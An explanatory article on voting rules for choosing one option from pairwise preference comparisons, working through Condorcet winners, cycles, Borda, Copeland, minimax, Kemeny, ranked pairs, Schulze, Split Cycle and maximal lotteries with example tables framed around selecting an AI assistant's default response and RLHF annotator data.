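# Voting rules for selecting one option from pairwise human preference comparisons

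## What is given, and what counts as a winner?

A voting rule turns the preferences of many people into one collective decision. Social choice theory, which studies these rules, grew up around elections, but its results hold for any options that people can rank or compare. The least demanding question to ask people is which of two options is better. AI developers ask this of the people who judge their systems' output, so choosing how an AI system should behave is closely related to choosing the winner of an election.

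Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to lend money to a brother. The assistant could recommend a decision (response A), set out the considerations on each side without recommending a decision (B), or reply only with questions about the user's circumstances (C). The developers want one default for such requests, and people disagree about which is best. Each response is an option, and everyone whose preference counts is a voter, including the annotators developers recruit to compare AI outputs. Voters need not be people. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each test task as a voter that ranks AI agents by how well they perform on it.

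Choosing a voting rule is harder with three or more options than with two. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because a voter switched to it.

### From single judgments to majorities

Each piece of data is one voter's judgment about one pair of options, such as preferring A to B. The pairwise share of X over Y is the fraction of all voters who prefer X to Y. The margin of X over Y is that share minus the share who prefer Y to X, in percentage points. If no voter is indifferent, you can calculate either number from the other. For example, a share of 60 percent means a margin of 60 − 40 = 20 points.

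The majority graph is a coarser summary that keeps only the direction of each majority. It has a point for every option and an arrow from X to Y whenever the margin of X over Y is positive. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) defines it in essentially this way.

Suppose 100 voters judge the three responses about the loan. Sixty like a clear recommendation and rank the responses A-B-C, best first. The other 40 think the assistant should not make such decisions for people and rank them B-C-A.

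*Three-response table: percentage of voters who prefer the row's response to the column's*

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – |

A beats B and C by 60–40 each, and B beats C by 100–0. The margins are 20, 20 and 100 points, and the majority graph has arrows from A to B, A to C and B to C.

### The Condorcet winner

In this table, A beats every other response by majority in head-to-head comparisons. An option that does this is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher who wrote about majority voting in 1785. There can be at most one, because two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other. When there are exact ties, Lanctot and colleagues distinguish a strong Condorcet winner, which wins every pairing, from a weak one, which wins or ties every pairing.

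The usual argument for choosing the Condorcet winner is that it is stable. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), a majority who all prefer the same alternative could overthrow any other choice. For example, if the developers chose B, 60 of the 100 voters could agree to replace it with A, but no majority would agree on a replacement for A. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. Theorists have catalogued dozens of such rules, which differ in how they choose when there is no Condorcet winner.

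The argument leaves out the fact that 40 voters put A last, while nobody puts B last. A head-to-head majority counts only which of the two options each voter ranks higher, so these 40 voters count against A exactly as they would if they had ranked it second. Whether a majority's favourite should beat an option that everybody ranks first or second is one of the oldest disputes in the field, going back to Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Well-established rules give different winners for this table.

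Pareto optimality is a much weaker requirement and almost indisputable. It means that if every voter prefers X to Y, the rule does not place Y above X. Here every voter prefers B to C, so a Pareto-optimal rule can choose A or B but not C.

### When majorities go in a circle

A Condorcet winner need not exist. For example, three voters might rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These 2–1 majorities form a Condorcet cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox: majority preferences can be circular even though no voter's are, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

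Cycles can sit inside larger patterns, too. Consider another request, with four candidate responses (the letters start afresh) and a large population of voters.

*Four-response table: margin of the row's response over the column's, in percentage points*

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +30 | −22 | +2 |
| B | −30 | – | +26 | +20 |
| C | +22 | −26 | – | +4 |
| D | −2 | −20 | −4 | – |

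A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Every response loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The stability argument now counts against every choice. If the developers choose A, 61 percent of voters would rather have C. If they switch to C, 63 percent would rather have B, and if they switch to B, 65 percent would rather have A.

Majorities can still narrow the choice to the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group by majority. In the four-response table, the Smith set is {A, B, C}. All three beat D, and no smaller group qualifies because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so any smaller group would leave out an option that beats one of its members. A Smith set always exists, and when there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that option, as with {A} in the three-response table.

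Requiring the winner to come from the Smith set rules out D, which loses to every other option. But D's largest defeat, by 20 points, is smaller than the largest defeat of A (22), C (26) or B (30). A rule that picks the option whose largest defeat is smallest would therefore choose D, even though a rule that counts defeats would rank it last.

Voters with complete, consistent rankings can produce such a table. *What majority decisions are possible* recounts McGarvey's theorem that, for any pattern of who beats whom, there is a set of voters with complete rankings whose majorities form that pattern. For example, suppose one voter ranks A-B-C-D and another D-C-A-B. They agree only that A is better than B, and they cancel out on every other pair. Fifteen such couples among 100 voters give A its 30-point margin over B and change no other margin. Similar couples supply the remaining margins, and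 some contribute to two at once. B-C-D-A with A-B-D-C, for instance, helps B against both C and D. In this way, 84 of the 100 voters are enough to produce the whole table, and the other 16 can be eight couples with exactly opposite rankings. Circular majorities are therefore not evidence that any voter was confused. How often they occur in practice is an empirical question.

### How much of the data a rule uses

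In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need. As *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) presents his scheme, a C1 rule needs only the majority graph, while a C2 rule also needs a number on each arrow. A rule that counts how many rivals each option beats is C1, so it treats B's 100–0 victory over C the same as A's 60–40 victory over B. A rule that adds up each option's pairwise shares is C2. (Many authors use C2 more broadly, for any rule that can be computed from pairwise counts, which includes every C1 rule.) Some rules, such as those defined in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, need only the order of the margins, so they depend on which wins are larger but not by how much.

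Other rules need information that no pairwise table contains. Plurality, for example, picks the option that the most voters rank first. Suppose that two voters rank A-B-C and C-B-A, and that in another electorate two voters rank B-A-C and C-A-B. Every pairwise share is 50 percent in both electorates, but A and C tie under plurality in the first, while B and C tie in the second.

Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, split the question of whether it is fair to ignore that difference into two simpler ones. They prove that, when all voters submit complete rankings, a rule depends only on the margins if and only if it meets two conditions. Preferential Equality requires that if two voters both rank X immediately above Y, swapping X and Y in either voter's ranking has the same effect on the outcome. Neutral Reversal requires that adding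 two voters with exactly opposite rankings does not change the outcome.

Their example of a violation of Preferential Equality uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes in each round. The candidates are a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37% | D-M-R |
| 3% | D-R-M |
| 32% | R-M-D |
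| 28% | M-R-D |

Under instant-runoff voting, M has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and R then defeats D. If the 3 percent who rank D-R-M now move M above R, M still drops out and R still wins. If instead 3 percent of the voters who rank R-M-D move M above R, R drops out first and M wins. Both changes raise M's lead over R from 65–35 to 68–32, so a rule based on margins would treat them alike, but under instant-runoff voting only the second group's change affects who wins.

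That is a good reason to work with margins, though not a conclusive one. Ding and colleagues concede that a designer might know that voters' first and second choices are generally further apart than their second and third, and could then reasonably weight the two exchanges differently. Neutral Reversal can also be doubted. In the electorate with one A-B-C voter and one C-B-A voter, one could argue that the two do not simply cancel out and that their disagreement favours B, the option in the middle. A rule that uses only margins cannot favour B on that ground.

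If voters may call two options equally good, a margin of two votes can come from a count of 2–0 or 4–2, so the margin alone no longer shows whether anyone preferred the losing option. Ding and colleagues found that two versions of the same rule, one using margins and the other using the winning side's vote count, select different candidates from the ballots of a 2007 Glasgow council election. In a large collection of online polls, the two versions disagreed in 9 percent of the cases without a Condorcet winner. Developers who offer annotators a "no preference" button therefore have to decide how to count those responses.

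### Full rankings and scattered comparisons

The main source of pairwise judgments about AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model after it has learned to produce text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and mark the response they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score, so that differences in score match the annotators' choices, usually using the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In this role the language model is called a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to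 each prompt. The procedure doesn't require anyone to pick a voting rule, but it still combines annotators' conflicting judgments into one score per response.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how the data differ from election ballots. A textbook election has a fixed, finite list of options and a fixed set of voters, and each voter ranks the whole list. In RLHF, the possible responses are endless, and annotators see only a sample of them. Each annotator judges a small part of that sample, few annotators judge each response, and nothing guarantees which annotators judge which responses. The annotators also may not represent the wider population.

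The first information lost is which judgments came from the same person. The three-response table comes from 100 rankings, each of which settles three comparisons. Three hundred annotators making one comparison each could produce the same table, but their answers would not reveal the two blocs of 60 and 40 behind it. A 60 percent share for A over B might come from a lasting division between two groups, or equally from people who all lean slightly towards A and waver. According to Halpern and colleagues, common practice in RLHF assumes something like the second explanation and treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment. Single comparisons cannot show which explanation is right or provide the first-place counts that plurality needs. Most methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues therefore use only the population's pairwise shares, which puts them in class C2.

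Even the shares are uncertain, because different people may judge different pairs. If people who favour plain recommendations judged A against B, and people who dislike them judged A against C, the two shares would describe different groups of voters, and the combined data could show a cycle or a Condorcet winner that exists in neither group. Assigning pairs to annotators at random removes this problem on average, but annotators never see most pairs of possible responses. For those pairs, a reward model's scores predict what voters would have preferred.

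## How do the rules that name one winner work?

Seven of the best-known rules for turning a table of pairwise shares into a winner are Borda, Copeland, minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle. All except Borda are Condorcet-consistent, so they agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner and differ only in how they deal with cycles. The seven rules give these winners for the three-response and four-response tables above.

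| Rule | Proposed | Three-response table | Four-response table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1770 | B | B |
| Copeland | 1951 | A | A, B and C tie |
| Minimax | 1969 | A | D |
| Kemeny | 1959 | A | A |
| Ranked pairs | 1987 | A | A |
| Schulze | 1997 | A | A |
| Split Cycle | 2020 | A | A |

All seven rules need only the margins, but computing the margins can be the slowest part of the work. If n voters rank m options, the obvious method looks up m(m − 1)/2 pairs in each of the n rankings, so the number of steps grows in proportion to n × m². Faster methods exist, but Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu argue in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) that their speed is limited, because with about as many voters as options, a method that needed clearly fewer than m^2.5 steps would also speed up a matrix problem that researchers have been unable to speed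 up for 30 years. Developers who collect single comparisons avoid this step and only tally the answers for each pair.

### Borda

Jean-Charles de Borda presented his rule to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. Each voter ranks the m options and gives 0 points to the last, 1 to the next, and so on up to m − 1 for their first choice. The option with the most points wins.

An option gets one point from a voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. Its total is therefore the sum of its pairwise vote counts, and you can calculate it from the table without seeing any rankings. On the three-response table, where 60 voters rank A-B-C and 40 rank B-C-A:

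- A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, which is also 60 + 60 from its row of the table.
- B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, or 40 + 100.
- C gets 40 × 1 = 40, or 40 + 0.

B wins, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A. The 60 voters put A one place above B, while the other 40 put B two places above A, so B leads by 40 × 2 − 60 × 1 = 20 points. Borda's defenders see the two-place gap as a sign of a stronger preference. They can also point out that B's average share against the other responses is 70 percent and A's is 60. (If every pair gets the same number of comparisons, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward model puts the responses in this same order.)

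Critics reply that the gap depends on which other options are on the list. In the four-response table, for example, the totals per 100 voters are 155 for A, 158 for B, 150 for C and 137 for D. Adding up each row of margins gives the same order, with sums of 10, 16, 0 and −26. B wins because of its 20-point victory over D, which loses to every other response. Without D, A would have 8 points and B and C would have −4 each, so A would win.

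Borda needs no procedure for breaking cycles, because it doesn't use the winner of each pairing. In a perfectly even cycle, each option's win and loss cancel out. Donald Saari, a mathematician and the best-known modern defender of Borda's rule, argues that they should. Suppose 90 more people judge the loan responses, and 30 of them hold each of the rankings A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. In this group every response comes first 30 times, second 30 times and last 30 times. That looks like a complete tie, and Saari thinks adding a complete tie should change nothing. The differences between Borda scores stay the same, but B now beats A by 100–90 and C by 130–60, so B replaces A as the Condorcet winner.

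A supporter of Condorcet can answer that the new group isn't neutral between A and B. Sixty of its 90 members prefer B to A, and it would be odd to ignore them when choosing between the two. The disagreement is over whether a voter's opinion of C tells you anything about A and B, as Borda's rule assumes.

Two options tie under Borda only if their totals are equal. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) gives an example with 13 voters: four rank Alice-Bob-Charlie, three Bob-Charlie-Alice, two Bob-Alice-Charlie and four Charlie-Alice-Bob. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place (a scale that changes the totals but never the order of the options), Alice and Bob both get 27. The organisers then need a separate tiebreak, such as the head-to-head result, which Alice wins 8–5, or a coin toss. Borda needs very little computation, about m² additions for m options once the table exists.

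### Copeland

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) defines an option's Copeland score as the number of options it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. An exact tie doesn't change either option's score, and the option with the highest score wins. Arthur Copeland proposed counting victories in 1951, although Ramon Llull had described much the same idea in the thirteenth century.

In the three-response table, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2. In the four-response table, A, B and C each have two wins and one loss, so they tie at 1, and D scores −3.

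Copeland's rule does not break a cycle of three, because it ignores margins and each option has one win and one loss inside the cycle. One defence of this is that only a majority has authority, and a cycle of majorities gives no reason to favour one member over another. The rule does narrow the choice to the Smith set. If the set contains s of the m options, each of them beats all m − s options outside it, while an outside option loses to all s members and can beat at most m − s − 1 others.

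Ignoring margins makes the result sensitive to noise. A beats D only 51–49. If D had won 51–49 instead, A's score would have dropped from 1 to −1 and A would have been out of contention. A change that small could easily come from which annotators were working that day.

Adding voters doesn't eliminate ties under Copeland's rule, because a large electorate can also have a three-way cycle. Holliday and Pacuit simulated 50,000 elections for each number of options, in the limit of very many voters. Copeland's rule left an average of 1.17 winners with three options, 1.31 with ten and 1.25 with thirty, so it needs a second rule to break ties. Like Borda, it takes about m² steps once the table exists.

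### Minimax

Paul Simpson described minimax in 1969 and Gerald Kramer in 1977, so it is also called Simpson–Kramer. Minimax scores each option by the largest margin by which any other option beats it, and the option with the smallest score wins. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it always wins, as A does in the three-response table.

On the four-response table minimax chooses D, whose worst defeat is the smallest although it loses to all the others.

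There is an argument for this result, even though it looks absurd. Schulze (2018) writes in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that a good rule should keep the number of overruled voters small, and that minimax was popular for a long time for this reason. If the developers choose D, at most 60 percent of voters will prefer any single other response. If they choose A, 61 percent will prefer C. Equivalently, D is the closest to being a Condorcet winner. With 100 voters, adding 21 who rank D first would make it one, whereas A would need 23.

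The case against D is that minimax compares options only by their worst defeats, regardless of whether those defeats form a cycle. A's 22-point defeat is part of a cycle, and larger majorities lead from A back to the response that beat it. Nothing similar offsets D's defeats. If every voter reversed their ranking, D would beat every other response, and minimax would still choose it. Schulze attributes to Saari the objection that a rule shouldn't name the same option as both the best and the worst. He also cites John Smith's 1973 objection that minimax can choose an option outside the Smith set, and Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 objection that it is vulnerable to clones.

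Ties are rare in large electorates, since two options would need worst defeats of exactly the same size. Finding the winner again takes about m² steps.

### Kemeny

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed searching for the whole ranking that agrees best with the voters and taking its top option as the winner. To score a ranking, go through every pair of options and count the voters who put that pair in the same order. If N(X, Y) is the number of voters who prefer X to Y, the ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₘ has the score

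Σ N(xᵢ, xⱼ), added up over all pairs with i < j.

The ranking with the highest score wins. The majorities it overrules have the smallest total margin, because each time a ranking goes against a majority, its score drops by that majority's margin.

On the three-response table, A-B-C overrules no majority and matches 220 of the 300 pairwise judgments. On the four-response table, every ranking has to overrule at least one majority in the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Three rankings overrule only one:

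| Ranking | Judgments matched, out of 600 | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D | 330 | C over A, 22 points |
| C-A-B-D | 326 | B over C, 26 points |
| B-C-A-D | 322 | A over B, 30 points |

The ranking A-B-C-D does best, so A wins. On this approach, the right way to break a cycle is to go against as few voters as possible, counting a voter once for each pair on which the ranking disagrees with them.

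Peyton Young gave the rule a second justification in the 1980s. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter independently judges each pair correctly with the same probability p > 1/2. If a ranking matches k of the 600 judgments, the probability of the data under that ranking is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. This is largest when k is largest, so the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the correct one. The evidence for it can still be weak. With p = 0.55, the data are only about 2.2 times as likely under A-B-C-D as under C-A-B-D, which would make C the winner.

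This justification applies only if the voters are estimating the same fact. If they disagree about whether an assistant should give advice on family loans, there may be no correct ranking. Young also noticed that the option at the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. When voters do barely better than chance, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner, which is B in the four-response table.

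Kemeny's rule is hard to compute when there are many options. Four options have 24 possible rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two quintillion. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as options are added, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This matters for a choice among hundreds of options, but not for one among six or eight candidate behaviours, because a computer can check every ranking of those almost instantly.

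Approximations can come close to the exact Kemeny ranking, though. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) give each option a numerical rating and replace the count of mismatched judgments with a smooth curve, so a computer can improve the ratings in small steps. On 865 sets of real rankings from a public archive, the average difference from the exact Kemeny ranking ranged from 0 to 4.3 percent of pairs. They also used the method to rank 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy, far too many for an exact search.

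Several rankings can share the highest score, and the rule doesn't include a way to break the tie. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, for example, three rankings tie, each with a different option on top.

### Ranked pairs

The economist Nicolaus Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987. The rule goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked. The locked majorities form a ranking, and its top option wins.

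On the three-response table B's 100-point win over C comes first, followed by A's two 20-point wins. There is nothing to skip, and A wins. The four-response table goes like this:

| Margin | Majority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A over B | Lock |
| 26 | B over C | Lock |
| 22 | C over A | Skip, because A is already above C by way of B |
| 20 | B over D | Lock |
| 4 | C over D | Lock |
| 2 | A over D | Lock |

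The final ranking is A-B-C-D. Supporters of C can fairly object that 61 percent of voters prefer C to A, but larger majorities prefer A to B (65 percent) and B to C (63 percent). The final ranking can always be defended this way. Holliday and Pacuit cite a proof by Thomas Zavist and Tideman that whenever the final ranking puts X above Y, a chain of majorities leads from X to Y, each at least as large as any majority for Y over X.

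Ranked pairs and Kemeny agree here, and a single family of rules connects them. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, take the margin of each majority that a ranking overrules, raise it to a power p, and choose the ranking with the smallest sum. When p is close to zero, every overruled majority counts about the same, so the best ranking is the one that overrules the fewest majorities, which is Slater's rule. When p = 1, the method is Kemeny's rule. When p is large enough, the result is always the ranked pairs ranking, provided that no margin is zero and no two are equal.

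In Aazami and Bray's example, one ranking overrules margins of 10 and 2, and another overrules margins of 5 and 8. With p = 1 the sums are 12 and 13, so the first ranking is better. With p = 2 they are 104 and 89, so the second is better. Choosing between Kemeny and ranked pairs therefore means deciding whether several small majorities can outweigh a large one. Kemeny allows this, but ranked pairs doesn't, however many small majorities there are. They also prove that powers are the only continuous weights that depend just on the size of a margin, never give a larger margin less weight, and produce the same ranking when every margin doubles.

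The weakness of ranked pairs is that when margins are equal, the winner can depend on which pair is locked first. Suppose C had beaten A by 26 points instead of 22, the same as B's margin over C. After A over B, the next step could be either one. If you lock B over C first, you skip C over A, and A wins. If you lock C over A first, you skip B over C, and C wins. Equal margins are common with small groups of annotators. If 20 people judge every pair and none is indifferent, each margin must be one of 11 sizes (0, 10, 20, ..., 100 points). Ten responses make 45 pairs, so many must have equal margins.

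According to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), Tideman's original version of ranked pairs returned every option that wins under some order of the tied majorities. This treats all options fairly, but ten tied majorities can be ordered in more than three million ways, and Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given option wins under any order is NP-hard. Because of this difficulty, Holliday and Pacuit could test ranked pairs only with six or seven options.

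*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) reports that Brill and Fischer suggested fixing the tie-breaking order for ranked pairs in advance. The rule then runs quickly and gives one winner, but a fixed order can favour some options over others. Zavist and Tideman used one voter's ranking to order the ties, which gives that voter more influence than the rest. Tideman later suggested running the rule once with each voter in that role and accepting every option that wins at least once. This treats voters equally and needs at most one run per voter, but it can again leave more than one winner.

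### Schulze

Markus Schulze proposed his rule in 1997 to repair minimax. It compares options through paths. A path from X to Y is a chain of majority wins that starts at X and ends at Y, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. X beats Y in Schulze's sense if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X. An option wins if no other option beats it in this sense. Schulze proved that these comparisons never form a cycle, so there is always at least one winner.

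*Four-response table: strength of the strongest path from the row's response to the column's*

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| B | 22 | – | 26 | 20 |
| C | 22 | 22 | – | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A has no majority over C, but the path from A to B to C has margins of 30 and 26, so its strength is 26. C's best path to A is its direct win, with a strength of 22, so A beats C by 26 to 22. A also beats B by 30 to 22 and D by 20 to 0, so A wins. D has no path to any other option and comes last, which avoids the problem minimax had with this table. A also wins on the three-response table, because no path leads to it.

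Schulze argues that the rule changes minimax as little as possible while meeting the objections of Smith, Tideman and Saari. He cites simulations by Wright in which the two rules agreed almost 99 percent of the time. The Debian software project adopted Schulze's rule in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and the Wikimedia Foundation used it for board elections in 2008, 2009 and 2011. By Schulze's own count, updated to October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members use it. This adoption shows that large groups can work with the rule, but not that it picks better winners than its rivals.

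Ranked pairs and Schulze usually pick the same winner, but they can differ. The following example is originally from Schulze. Margins are in votes, and the options have new letters to avoid confusion with the earlier tables.

*Margin of the row's option over the column's, in votes*

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| X | −4 | – | +10 | −12 |
| Y | −6 | −10 | – | +8 |
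| Z | +2 | +12 | −8 | – |

Ranked pairs locks Z over X (12) and X over Y (10), then skips Y over Z (8). It locks the remaining three majorities, ending with Z over W, so Z wins. Under Schulze's rule, the path from W to Y to Z has a strength of 6, while Z's best path to W is its direct win by 2, so W beats Z. W also beats X and Y, by 6 to 2 each, and is therefore the winner.

The two rules treat Y's 8-vote win against Z differently. Ranked pairs discards it because larger majorities put Z above X and X above Y, while Schulze's rule uses it as a link in W's path to Z. The argument for W is that its only defeat is by 2 votes, whereas Z loses to Y by 8, but a majority prefers Z to W. Kemeny's rule picks Z. No value of p in Aazami and Bray's family makes W the winner, because any ranking with W on top overrules both Z's win over W and a win of at least 8 votes in the cycle of X, Y and Z.

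Schulze's rule can produce ties, but they become rare as the number of voters grows. In the altered four-response table, where C's margin over A equals B's margin over C, A and C tie under both Schulze's rule and Tideman's original rule.

The standard way to find the strongest paths starts with the direct wins. Then, for every option K and every pair X and Y, it checks whether going through K gives a stronger path from X to Y than the best one so far. This takes about m³ steps. Sornat and colleagues found a method that identifies all the winners in about m² steps, which is the size of the table, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly.

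When there are very many options, it helps to spread the work over many processors. Csar, Lackner and Pichler show in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* that Schulze's rule is well suited to this. Checking whether W beats Z only requires knowing which paths of a given strength exist, and many processors can search for paths at the same time. The problem is NL-complete, and every problem in NL has a fast parallel method. Their implementation finished in minutes on data from Spotify's daily music charts, with up to 18,400 options and 160 million margins.

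Csar and colleagues contrast this with ranked pairs, which they classify as P-complete even with a fixed order for ties. Extra processors almost certainly can't speed up P-complete problems much. In ranked pairs, whether to lock a majority depends on all the larger ones already locked, so the decisions have to be made in order. Their proof is less secure than the result for Schulze. It starts from evaluating a Boolean formula, which they describe as P-complete, but Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that formulas can be evaluated quickly in parallel. The problem known to be P-complete is evaluating a circuit, in which one intermediate result can feed into several later ones. This doesn't matter when choosing among a few dozen options, because either rule runs almost instantly on one machine.

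### Split Cycle

Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit introduced Split Cycle in 2020. They later learned that Jobst Heitzig had described nearly the same set of winners on an election-methods mailing list in 2004. The rule takes two steps:

1. In each cycle, find the win with the smallest margin (or the wins, if several tie for smallest).
2. Once you have been through every cycle, discard all of those wins. The wins that remain count as defeats, and any option without a defeat is a winner.

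There is always at least one winner. If every option still had a defeat, some of those defeats would form a cycle, and step 2 would already have discarded the weakest defeat in that cycle.

The four-response table has only one cycle, and the narrowest win in it is C's over A, by 22 points. Without that win, A defeats B, B defeats C, and all three defeat D, so A is the only undefeated response. The three-response table has no cycles, so every win counts as a defeat and A wins again.

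Holliday and Pacuit give three reasons for breaking cycles this way. First, they argue that a cycle shows the voters are collectively inconsistent, and that the sensible response is to require a larger majority before one option can eliminate another, but only as large as needed to remove the inconsistency. In the four-response table, the cycle disappears once a win has to exceed 22 points. Second, they argue that the higher bar should apply only inside the cycle. D is in no cycle, so A's 2-point win still eliminates D, and Split Cycle avoids the minimax result. Third, they argue that only an option with a direct majority over X should be able to eliminate X.

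The last point is a criticism of Schulze's rule, which eliminates Z because of W in the example with W, X, Y and Z, even though more voters prefer Z to W. Holliday and Pacuit think this outcome would be hard to justify to Z's supporters. Split Cycle discards Z's win over W, the weakest link in the cycle of Z, W and Y, and Y's win over Z, the weakest link in the cycle of Z, X and Y, so W and Z are both undefeated. Every winner under Schulze or ranked pairs also wins under Split Cycle, so when Split Cycle names one winner, all three rules agree.

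Split Cycle produces more ties. Holliday and Pacuit argue that these are worth accepting, because the other two rules often reach a single winner in a dubious way. In the same example, Z would win under all three rules if W were not an option. A majority prefers Z to W, but adding W makes Z lose under Schulze's rule. Under ranked pairs, W would win without X, and W beats X by 4 votes, but adding X changes the winner from W to Z. Split Cycle keeps both W and Z. In simulations with seven options, more than half of the elections in which Schulze's rule chose fewer winners than Split Cycle included a case where adding an option eliminated a winner that a majority preferred to it. For ranked pairs, with six or seven options, the figure was around 85 percent.

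The extra ties are fairly uncommon with few options. In simulations with very many voters, Split Cycle left an average of 1.01 winners with four options, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. With seven options and up to a few thousand voters, it produced a tie in only about 1 percent more elections than Schulze's rule. To break a tie, Holliday and Pacuit suggest a random draw among the undefeated options or a second vote between them.

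Listing every cycle would be slow because the number of cycles can grow very quickly with the number of options. Schulze's paths give a faster method, since X defeats Y under Split Cycle exactly when X's direct margin over Y is positive and larger than the strength of the strongest path from Y back to X. This takes about m³ steps for m options, the same as the standard version of Schulze's rule. With three options and no zero or equal margins, Split Cycle always names a single winner, so the choice of tiebreak matters only with four or more.

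## When should the winner be drawn by lot?

For every response in the four-response table, a majority prefers some other response. The developers could instead draw the winner at random, with probabilities calculated from the margins. A lottery is a probability distribution over the options, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats by expected margin.

The expected margin of one lottery over another is the average margin of a response drawn from the first over a response drawn from the second. When it is zero, a randomly chosen voter is equally likely to prefer either draw.

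### A game played on the margins

The choice can be modelled as a zero-sum game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's pick. The first player receives the margin of their response over the other one, and the second player loses the same amount. Players do better to randomise than to pick the same response every time, because an opponent who expects A can win with C, and one who expects C can win with B.

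John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that every such game has a value, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee with the right mix and that the second player can stop them from exceeding. Here both players choose from the same responses and use the same table, so neither has an advantage and the value is zero. Some mix therefore averages at least zero against anything the opponent does. That mix is a maximal lottery, so every margin table has one.

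To calculate it, find probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy one condition for each option Y:

Σ p(X) × margin(X, Y) ≥ 0, added up over all options X.

Checking single options is enough, because a mix of options can't do better against the lottery than the best option in the mix. These conditions form a linear program, which standard software solves in time that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

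With four responses, you can calculate the mix by hand. A gains 30 points whenever the mix draws B and loses 22 whenever it draws C, so the mix needs 30 parts of C for every 22 parts of B to stop A from coming out ahead. B gains 26 points against C and loses 30 against A, so the mix also needs 26 parts of A for every 30 parts of C. Of the 78 parts in total, A gets 26 (33 percent), B gets 22 (28 percent), C gets 30 (38 percent) and D gets none.

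| Rival response | Expected margin of the mix over it, in points |
|---|---|
| A | (22 × −30 + 30 × 22) / 78 = 0 |
| B | (26 × 30 + 30 × −26) / 78 = 0 |
| C | (26 × −22 + 22 × 26) / 78 = 0 |
| D | (26 × 2 + 22 × 20 + 30 × 4) / 78 = 7.8 |

No response gains against this mix. D, the minimax winner, loses to it by 7.8 points on average.

The lottery is most likely to draw C, although none of the rules that name a single winner for this table picks it. C is the only response that beats A, and it does so by just 22 points. Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all disregard that win because it is the smallest in the cycle. In the lottery, that win has to offset A's 30-point win over B, and because it is small, C must have a high probability.

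If 2.5 percent of the voters change their minds and put C above A, C's margin over A rises from 22 to 27 points. B's 26-point win over C is then the smallest in the cycle, so Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all switch their winner from A to C. The lottery changes gradually, to 31 percent for A, 33 for B and 36 for C. C's chance falls even though the only change in opinion was in its favour, because C now beats A by more, so less weight on C is needed to offset B's loss to A.

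The lottery gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1, as it does for A in the three-response table, so the choice is random only when there is no Condorcet winner. The solution is also nearly always unique. If two options split the voters 50–50, every mix of the two is maximal. But Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, point out that there is only one maximal lottery whenever an odd number of voters submit complete rankings. If an even number of voters have submitted complete rankings and several lotteries are maximal, adding one more such voter therefore leaves only one.

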